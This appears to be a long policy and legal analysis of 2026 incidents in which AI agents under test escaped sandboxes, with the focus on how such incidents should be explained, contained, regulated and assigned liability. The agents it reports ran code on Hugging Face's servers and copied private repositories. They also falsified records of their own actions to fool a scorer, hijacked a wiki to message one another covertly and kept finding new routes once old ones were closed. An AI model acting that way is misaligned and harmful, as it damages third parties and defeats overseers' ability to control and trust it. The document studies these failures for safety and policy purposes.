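People who agree on the facts of these incidents explain them differently. One possible explanation is that the agents had aims of their own and worked against the people in charge of them. Some of their behavior fits this explanation. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

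But METR's evidence mostly suggests that the agents were not hostile. They falsified records because they expected the scorer to read them, and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic found that in its own four incidents the models were only trying to solve the exercise, did not try to conceal their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. These incidents give no reason to believe that the agents had hidden aims, but they cannot rule them out, because a hostile agent might behave the same way while it waited for a better opportunity.

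OpenAI's explanation, that the agents were trying to complete their tasks and the attack was a by-product, fits the facts best. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and the spreadsheet agent in May had also met a task it could not finish. This pattern provides a rough version of the control that the obstacle test needs, because agents mostly began looking for a workaround when they had a reason to. It is only rough because OpenAI had not assigned the impossible tasks as an experiment.

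Calling the attack on Hugging Face ordinary persistence can make it sound more harmless than it was. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objected that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary when it is not. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. Whether the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face or only get a better score made little difference to the company, because they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

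The developers' own engineering also deserves much of the blame. OpenAI set impossible tasks, gave supposedly isolated agents a service they could all write to, and kept a test running after an alarm. AISI admitted that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's four incidents to a misconfigured test, not to a model deciding to break out. Anthropic's models had good reason to think their targets were simulated, since they had been told so in their instructions.

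Poor engineering explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why only some models attacked. AISI's models all faced the same challenge, yet Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. If the environment were the only cause, the models would have behaved similarly, and correcting the false information should have greatly changed what Mythos 5 did.

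Persistence and poor engineering therefore explain most of what happened. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about its own incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, treating them as failures of both security and training.

### Precautions that suit every explanation

A developer doesn't have to settle this argument before acting, because many of the best precautions are the same in each case. The most important is to contain an agent with controls it cannot change. After its own incident, AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". A network with no route to the internet keeps an agent from reaching it, whether the agent is hostile, persistent or acting on a false instruction.

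Agents should also have access only to what their tasks require, and should act under identities that investigators can trace. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes both principles, along with records that others can audit. OpenAI had let many agents share credentials for its software service, which made it harder to see which agent was doing what. The records need protection too. Agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some logs they could reach. Investigators did not see them succeed in editing the original source of the transcripts, without which METR could not have reconstructed much of what happened.

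Monitoring helps under each explanation because it can catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, as AISI notes in its *Technical primer* (2026). But it must be fast enough to prevent harm. When an agent tries to escape from a test, a system built by Anthropic blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff also need to know when an alarm means they must stop a test. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued.

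METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations matter because some remedies depend on the cause. If the developer's engineering was at fault, correcting the configuration may be enough for testing to resume. If the agents were too persistent, the developer should also check that tasks are possible, give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck, and reward them for using it. If an agent had hostile aims, it could learn to give the expected report and wait, so good behavior after retraining would be a poor reason to relax its containment.

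## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to attack the company. The agents can't compensate a victim in that position, because they own nothing and no court recognises them as persons.

A regulator can assume that an AI agent will look for ways around its restrictions and still hold a company responsible for what the agent does. California took both positions when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models "can often take destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". It also dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. The two positions are compatible because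 the law has long held people liable for harm caused by their dogs, bulls and employees, all of which act on their own.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also wants companies to answer for their agents, but he would treat the agents as tools. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that in remarks on 25 September he criticised human-sounding descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies. When somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" His comparison fits an agent that carries out a harmful instruction, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered.

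### What a victim would have to prove

Under product liability, a seller pays for harm that a defect in its product causes. In many US states, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Comparisons between AI models could provide that evidence. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 broke out of its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, so someone harmed by Mythos 5 could cite Opus 5.5 as the safer alternative, if Anthropic could have built something like it by the time it released Mythos 5.

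But product liability generally applies to things a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was still testing the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all. The European Union's revised product liability directive includes software, and it gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules into national law. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Part of the bill is close to ordinary negligence. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, notes that it would make developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care.

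Negligence means carelessness that causes harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for it in 1947. A defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it and $L$ the loss. Suppose that pausing a test after an alarm would cost $1 million, and that carrying on brings a 5% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so carrying on is careless.

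The test assumes that the precaution works, but it may not work against a hazard that adapts. When OpenAI closed the routes its agents had been using, the agents soon found others, so this easy precaution seems to have reduced $P$ very little. A court that considered only whether the company had repaired each fault it found would be treating the agents as a hazard that does not adapt. It should also consider whether the containment would have held against agents looking for another gap.

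Some activities carry strict liability, which makes a defendant legally responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The rule goes back to an 1868 English case in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts now apply it mainly to activities such as blasting. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

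Running tens of thousands of hacking agents with some of their safeguards off is uncommon, but strict liability doesn't apply to an activity that reasonable care would make safe. A network with no route to the internet might well have contained the agents. A developer could therefore avoid strict liability by showing that good containment was available, though its failure to use it would then look careless. The argument for strict liability gets stronger as agents get better at escaping well-built containment.

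Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable for a driver who had blocked a rival's bus. The company had given its drivers written orders not to do this, but the driver was trying to win business for the company. An AI agent that breaks a restriction to finish its task is in much the same position. The Hugging Face attack is less like the bus case, because the agents were mostly trying to fool OpenAI's own scorer, which is closer to an employee falsifying a timesheet.

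The employer's rule also applies only if the employee did something legally wrong, and many wrongs require an intention. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts stop looking for intentions in the software and judge the people and companies that use it by objective standards of behaviour.

### Wild animals, domestic animals and AI agents

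In animal law, strict liability depends partly on the type of animal. Under the usual American rule, anyone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if the harm results from a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category and that the keeper knew or had reason to know about. Otherwise, the victim has to prove negligence.

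Liability can depend on the category something belongs to rather than on how dangerous the individual is. In a 1957 English case, a small dog ran at a line of circus elephants, and one elephant went after it and knocked over a booth with people inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a species counted as dangerous.

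Legal scholars have compared AI systems to animals for years. Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* appeared in 2018. No court seems to have applied the animal rules to an AI agent, but they might give these answers if one did:

| System | Wild-animal test | Domestic-animal test |
|---|---|---|
| Booking assistant with no record of getting around restrictions | Not met | Not met |
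| Commercial agent with documented incidents | Probably not met | Met for harm of the same kind, if the tendency is abnormal |
| Experimental hacking model with safeguards off | Arguably met | Met once the developer has reason to know, if the tendency is abnormal |

OpenAI would have trouble denying knowledge after its agents' earlier attempts and the alarm in June. California alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

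The word "abnormal" is a bigger obstacle. Under the American rule, the owner of a bull isn't strictly liable merely because bulls are dangerous, since that is normal for bulls. Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute checked for cheating had sometimes tried it, so a developer could argue that its agent behaved as such agents normally do. That would be a strange reason for leniency, and it would invite the reply that a whole category with a dangerous tendency should be treated like elephants, whose owners are strictly liable.

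English law handles this situation better. Under the Animals Act 1971, a keeper can also be strictly liable for behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses panicked, escaped from their field and caused a crash on a main road. Horses don't usually run into traffic, but frightened ones may, and their keepers knew this. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two. AI agents that behave well until they get an impossible task would fit this rule about circumstances fairly closely.

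A knowledge test also works badly when the hazard changes every few months. An owner's knowledge of one dog doesn't count as knowledge of its puppies, and a developer could likewise argue that it learned little about its next model from incidents with the last one. The sharp drop in sandbox-breaking that Anthropic measured between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would support that argument. A developer that releases models quickly might never be selling one with a bad record. The wild-animal test avoids this problem because it bases liability on the species, whatever the individual animal's record.

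Liability tests based on what a company knew may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for incidents, it then knew about whatever it found. In American tort law, "reason to know" usually means having information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact in question, with no duty to investigate. "Should have known" is stricter because it also covers facts that a reasonable investigation would have uncovered. "Should have known" seems much better for AI agents, since companies can search their own records at a modest cost.

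Even a court that accepted the comparison to animals might award Hugging Face little. The animal rules cover physical harm, meaning injuries and damage to tangible property. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence and product cases, so copied code and weeks of staff time may not qualify for compensation. Legislators can change such limits. Many US states, including California, already make owners pay for dog bites whether or not they knew the dog was dangerous.

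### Hacking without a human hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the law is poorly suited to AI agents because it applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer.

Robert Tappan Morris argued on appeal that he had never meant his worm to do any damage. The court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intended the access, and he had written the worm to get into other people's computers. As far as anybody has shown, no OpenAI employee intended the agents to get into Hugging Face's servers. Staff may have ignored signs of danger, but that is carelessness or at most recklessness, which falls short of the intent required in Morris's case.

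A victim can't easily get around this with a civil claim under the same statute. The claim requires a violation of the statute, which also expressly bars civil suits for negligent software design.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is true in some cases, but a careless company can still face a negligence claim, and California did not need the hacking law to sue OpenAI. The gap is in cases where nobody intended the harm and nobody was careless enough for a court to find them negligent. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes making AI companies liable for the conduct of their systems.

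### When the developer and the deployer are different companies

OpenAI had built, trained and launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but most businesses will use agents that run on another company's model. Suppose a retailer asks such an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to get them. The retailer may argue that its instruction was harmless and that it could not have foreseen the break-in, while the developer may argue that the retailer chose the task and gave the agent its tools. If both took reasonable care, the supplier has no negligence claim against either. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the remaining gaps in liability mostly concern model developers.

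Courts have less difficulty when one company has both roles. In June, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

Legislators could close the gap by deciding in advance which one party is liable. The main international nuclear conventions hold only the plant operator liable, whether or not it was at fault, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the operator or the reactor's builder made the mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text instead has separate sections for developers and deployers. It isn't obvious which party to choose for AI agents, because the developer is better placed to change how the model behaves, but the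 deployer decides which tools and permissions it gets.

### What the law of agency can add

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the "principal", and under that person's control, as a broker or company director does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents.

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when to report back, or whether the agent may pass work to other agents. Human agents face the same uncertainty, and the law requires them to stay within their authority, to put the principal's interests first, and usually to get permission before delegating work that calls for judgement. Kolt groups the difficulties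 under information, authority, loyalty and delegation.

The rules on authority can also protect outsiders. If a company's buyer has a $1,000 limit that the supplier doesn't know about and orders $5,000 of stock, the company may still have to pay, because the supplier had good reason to think the buyer was authorised to place the order. A court could treat an AI agent's purchases the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's early agent, Operator, spent a user's money without authorisation. If the same rule applied, the shop might keep the money and the user would have to recover it from OpenAI.

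Kolt's more important conclusion is that the usual ways of controlling human agents may not work on AI agents. Principals rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but AI agents make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale people can't follow. Unlike a broker who cheats, an AI agent has no bonus, licence or freedom to lose. Training gives developers something like an incentive scheme, but Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning shows how such a scheme can hide misconduct. Kolt therefore argues for new legal and technical infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activity visible.

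Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act draws on the same tradition. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the draft would give providers duties like those of a trustee. They would have to act prudently, keep records that users could review, and get a user's specific consent before passing authority to other agents. The last duty is a sensible response to incidents like the one at OpenAI, where agents took assignments from one another. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability among the bill's open questions, including liability when an agent exceeds its authority because of an error.

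### Bills, statements and lawsuits in 2026

Two proposals in Congress would deal with liability more directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the hacking law and create both criminal and civil liability (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). A few days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

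| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators | They knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | They lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known the agent could hack |
| Trahan draft | Developers | The system caused harm, even if they took reasonable care |

The Hawley–Murphy test for developers resembles the domestic-animal rule and uses the better wording about knowledge. But it concerns whether the developer knew that its agent *could* hack, which a developer of advanced models could hardly deny now, so most disputes would probably be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Trahan's draft is closer to the wild-animal rule and would cover cases where everybody had been careful. Neither proposal appears to have advanced since October, and Roll Call's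 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Regulators have mostly relied on existing law. Ferguson thinks it is too early for new statutes and that the FTC should enforce the ones it has. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which suggests companies will need records of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

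Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms launching such agents (DRCF, 2026), complaining that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). A week later the Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). This prevents a bank from blaming its software, but it doesn't settle whether the bank can recover its losses from the developer.

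California's suit rests on two state laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state therefore doesn't have to show that there was a human hacker or a defective product. It wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, and alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents.

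If the court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, the court-ordered changes California is seeking probably matter more than the penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The case is still at an early stage.

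Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the state's claims. Lawyers often plead several theories at once, and they have more reason to here because nobody yet knows which theories courts will accept for AI systems.

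### Could liability do the job by itself?

Stanciuc quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, telling Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators liable for what they build. This makes sense because developers know their systems better than any regulator does and can choose the cheapest precautions that work. A harmless tool costs its maker little under a liability rule, so mistaking it for an adversary does less damage than it would under a licensing scheme. Liability also suits a responsive hazard in one way. A rule that names particular safeguards may be out of date once agents find a way around them, but a company that pays for the harm has to consider every way its agents could cause it.

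The argument supports strict liability better than it supports current law. If the hacking statute requires intent and a careful developer owes nothing, creators are not liable for everything they build. An administration that wants to rely on lawsuits therefore has a reason to support something like Trahan's draft rather than oppose new legislation.

Strict liability has its own limits, because a company can't pay more than it has and victims can't sue a company they can't find. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of a precaution, $\Delta p$ the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster, $H$ the harm, $A$ the most the company could pay, and $t$ the share of cases in which victims can trace the harm to it. A company that considers only its own costs will take the precaution when

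$$c < t \times \Delta p \times \min(H, A)$$

Suppose a worm would do $100 billion of damage, about what Halstead and Righetti thought a modified NotPetya could have done. A precaution costing $20 million a year that lowered the yearly chance of such a worm from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would save society an expected $50 million a year, so it would be well worth buying.

| Most the company could pay | Share of cases traced | Expected liability avoided each year | Takes the precaution? |
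|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | All | $50 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | One in five | $10 million | No |
| $10 billion | All | $5 million | No |
| $10 billion | One in five | $1 million | No |

The known damage from the incidents of 2026 was far below these limits, and the largest developers could have paid for all of it. The limits matter for rare disasters, small companies, and agents built on open-weight models, whose operators may be impossible to identify.

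Weil proposed a partial remedy in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to insure. In the example, the company with $10 billion would leave $90 billion unpaid. If there were 1,000 traceable near misses for every disaster, adding $90 million to the damages for each near miss would cover that shortfall. But a judge would have to estimate how close each incident came to catastrophe, and such estimates are especially unreliable for hazards that respond to defences. The extra damages also wouldn't address harm that nobody can trace.

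Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem as well. American nuclear operators must insure each site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Together, the insurance and the fund would provide about $16 billion. Congress capped the industry's liability at roughly that amount, but has never treated the money as a substitute for containment buildings, guards and inspections.

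## What triggers stricter duties in current AI rules

Nuclear operators need guards and inspections because of what a reactor could do, even if it has never had an accident. Legislators who want similar precautions for AI have to decide which systems need them. Under the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York, stricter duties depend mostly on what a system is for, the computing power used to train it, and the developer's revenue. None of these laws has a separate category for AI agents.

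### The EU: purpose and computing power

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". This definition covers spam filters as well as AI agents, because it requires only a little autonomy and makes adaptiveness optional. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act never defines "agent", and calls this a deliberate choice that saved legislators from updating the definition whenever designs changed.

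Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are certain regulated products and their safety components, or systems meant for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. Nannini and colleagues' catalogue of common agents classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. It does not classify an agent that writes code, runs it in a terminal and deploys it as high-risk, though that agent must meet transparency rules and sometimes product-security rules.

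The coding agent has far more opportunity to get around a restriction. The Act's ranking still makes sense for its own purpose, because a biased screening tool can deny people jobs without getting around any restriction. But a safety planner can infer almost nothing from a system's high-risk status about whether it adapts to safeguards. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

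The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Its criteria include how autonomous a model is and which tools it can use, and they are the closest the Act comes to a trigger for agents. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice must assess the risk of losing control of a systemic-risk model, among other risks.

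Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies a common rule of thumb to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. It multiplies six by the number of parameters $N$ (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens $D$ (the pieces of text in the training data):

$$6ND = 6 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

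Llama 3.1 is therefore above the EU's threshold but below the $10^{26}$ that California and New York use. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well below both thresholds. A model of that size can run on a single high-end processor, which was enough for the experimental worm in Toronto. Someone could probably build a similar worm on a model that no compute threshold covers.

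Osogami's main objection to these thresholds is that an agent's reasoning ability increasingly comes from computation during use, when it searches through possible plans. Legislators could count that computation too, but it is unclear what a single run includes when many copies of an agent can work in parallel and one agent can save its results for another to use later.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act more broadly for tacitly assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That would make unpredictability a reason to keep a system off the market, much as the Red Cross proposes for weapons, but only for agents already classed as high-risk because of their use.

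### When a test escapes from the laboratory

The incidents of summer 2026 are the Commission's first chance to find out how far the Act reaches. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of [the attack on Hugging Face] from a corporate blog".

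By mid-October, the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

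OpenAI has also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over to send each other messages. Companies must file such reports "without undue delay", but the European Commission would not say when OpenAI sent this one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were still experimental, so the exemption seems to apply. But under the same provision, "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion", and the agents attacked real servers.

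OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything on those servers. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, run to gather data. On that reading, a company would lose the exemption by running a careful trial with volunteers, but keep it if its agents escaped a simulation and attacked a third party. That result would be odd, but the wording gives OpenAI a reasonable argument for it.

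The Act's text also supports the other side. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly. The Act's preamble excuses models used purely for internal processes, but only if this does not affect the rights of individuals. A break-in at another company might affect those rights, for example if the servers held personal data. Anthropic's position may be weaker than OpenAI's if any of the models it tested were already on sale, because the testing exemption applies only before release.

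An exemption for testing makes sense for a passive hazard. A relief valve on a test bench cannot hurt anyone in the next building, and companies would learn less if every experiment needed a permit. But testing may be the most dangerous stage for AI agents, because developers switch off the agents' safeguards and tell them to hack.

### California and New York: large developers and large harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, avoids this difficulty because it covers risks from the development, storage and use of a model as well as from its release. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their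 internal use of models.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk.

That definition covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers must also describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. The legislators clearly considered systems that work against their safeguards, but a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

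The duty to report incidents is narrower still:

| What happens | When the developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, copies or alters the model's weights (its parameters) | If this results in death or injury |
| The developer loses control of the model | If this causes death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | If this results in harm |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | If this happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

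A model that deceives its developer can therefore be reportable before anyone gets hurt. But if a model found an unguarded network connection and copied itself to rented servers without deceiving anyone, neither law would clearly require a report until somebody was injured or the damage became enormous. The harm requirement was partly a concession to opponents of the California bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

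The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could have made it reportable in California. The agents falsified records, and the exception for tests might not apply because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool a scorer, not its monitoring, and that the attack did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Both arguments are debatable, and the developer judges them first.

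Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters for a hazard that reproduces. The worms that Anthropic's researchers warned about might double every three days. At that rate, a worm would be twice as large after 72 hours and 32 times as large after 15 days.

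### When companies stop assuming a model is cooperative

Both state laws leave developers to define which capabilities call for more precautions. The developers' own safety frameworks are more direct than any of the three laws about when to stop trusting a model.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added two levels of "instrumental reasoning" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind tests these two abilities separately. At the lower level, it planned to have software monitor the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, that monitoring would no longer be enough, and the company left the remedy to further research.

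In 2025, Anthropic's policy required additional safety work once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic has since revised the policy and now publishes risk reports that discuss such risks.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework covers safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model. But it lists deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards only as research topics, without thresholds.

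All these thresholds measure what a model can do. This is sensible up to a point, since an uncooperative model that can't do much is not very dangerous. But a fairly weak model with useful access can still get around a restriction, and it would stay below the thresholds however often it did so. A stronger model that underperforms in tests may appear to be below a threshold it has already passed. The company can also move the threshold, and California requires only that it publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

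### Proposals that target agents directly

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, the maximum sequence length, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take $T$ actions in a row once there is enough evidence that sequences of $T-1$ actions are very low-risk. Anyone with reliable logs could count the actions.

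The proposal assumes that one more action adds little risk. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and a million of six. Evidence about five-action sequences doesn't cover the sixth action, and an agent that spends five steps finding a password may use it on the sixth. The assumption also fails if an agent behaves well until it expects less supervision, a possibility that Osogami raises. Some of his enforcement suggestions make this worse because they rely on the agent to count its own actions and stop at the limit, which is much less safe than using a counter outside the agent.

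A developer could avoid the limit by packing a thousand commands into one script and counting it as a single action, or by asking a person to click "continue" every hour. Several agents could also divide the work. Osogami would count their actions together but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The rule would be too strict for an agent that sorts a million photographs into folders, and Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk.

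*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency inside the model. It defines agency by how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. Small classifiers would measure each quality from the model's activations, and software would adjust the activations until the measurement matched a chosen setting. Regulators could then set a maximum for all systems and stricter limits on agency for sensitive uses, and insurers could charge more for higher settings.

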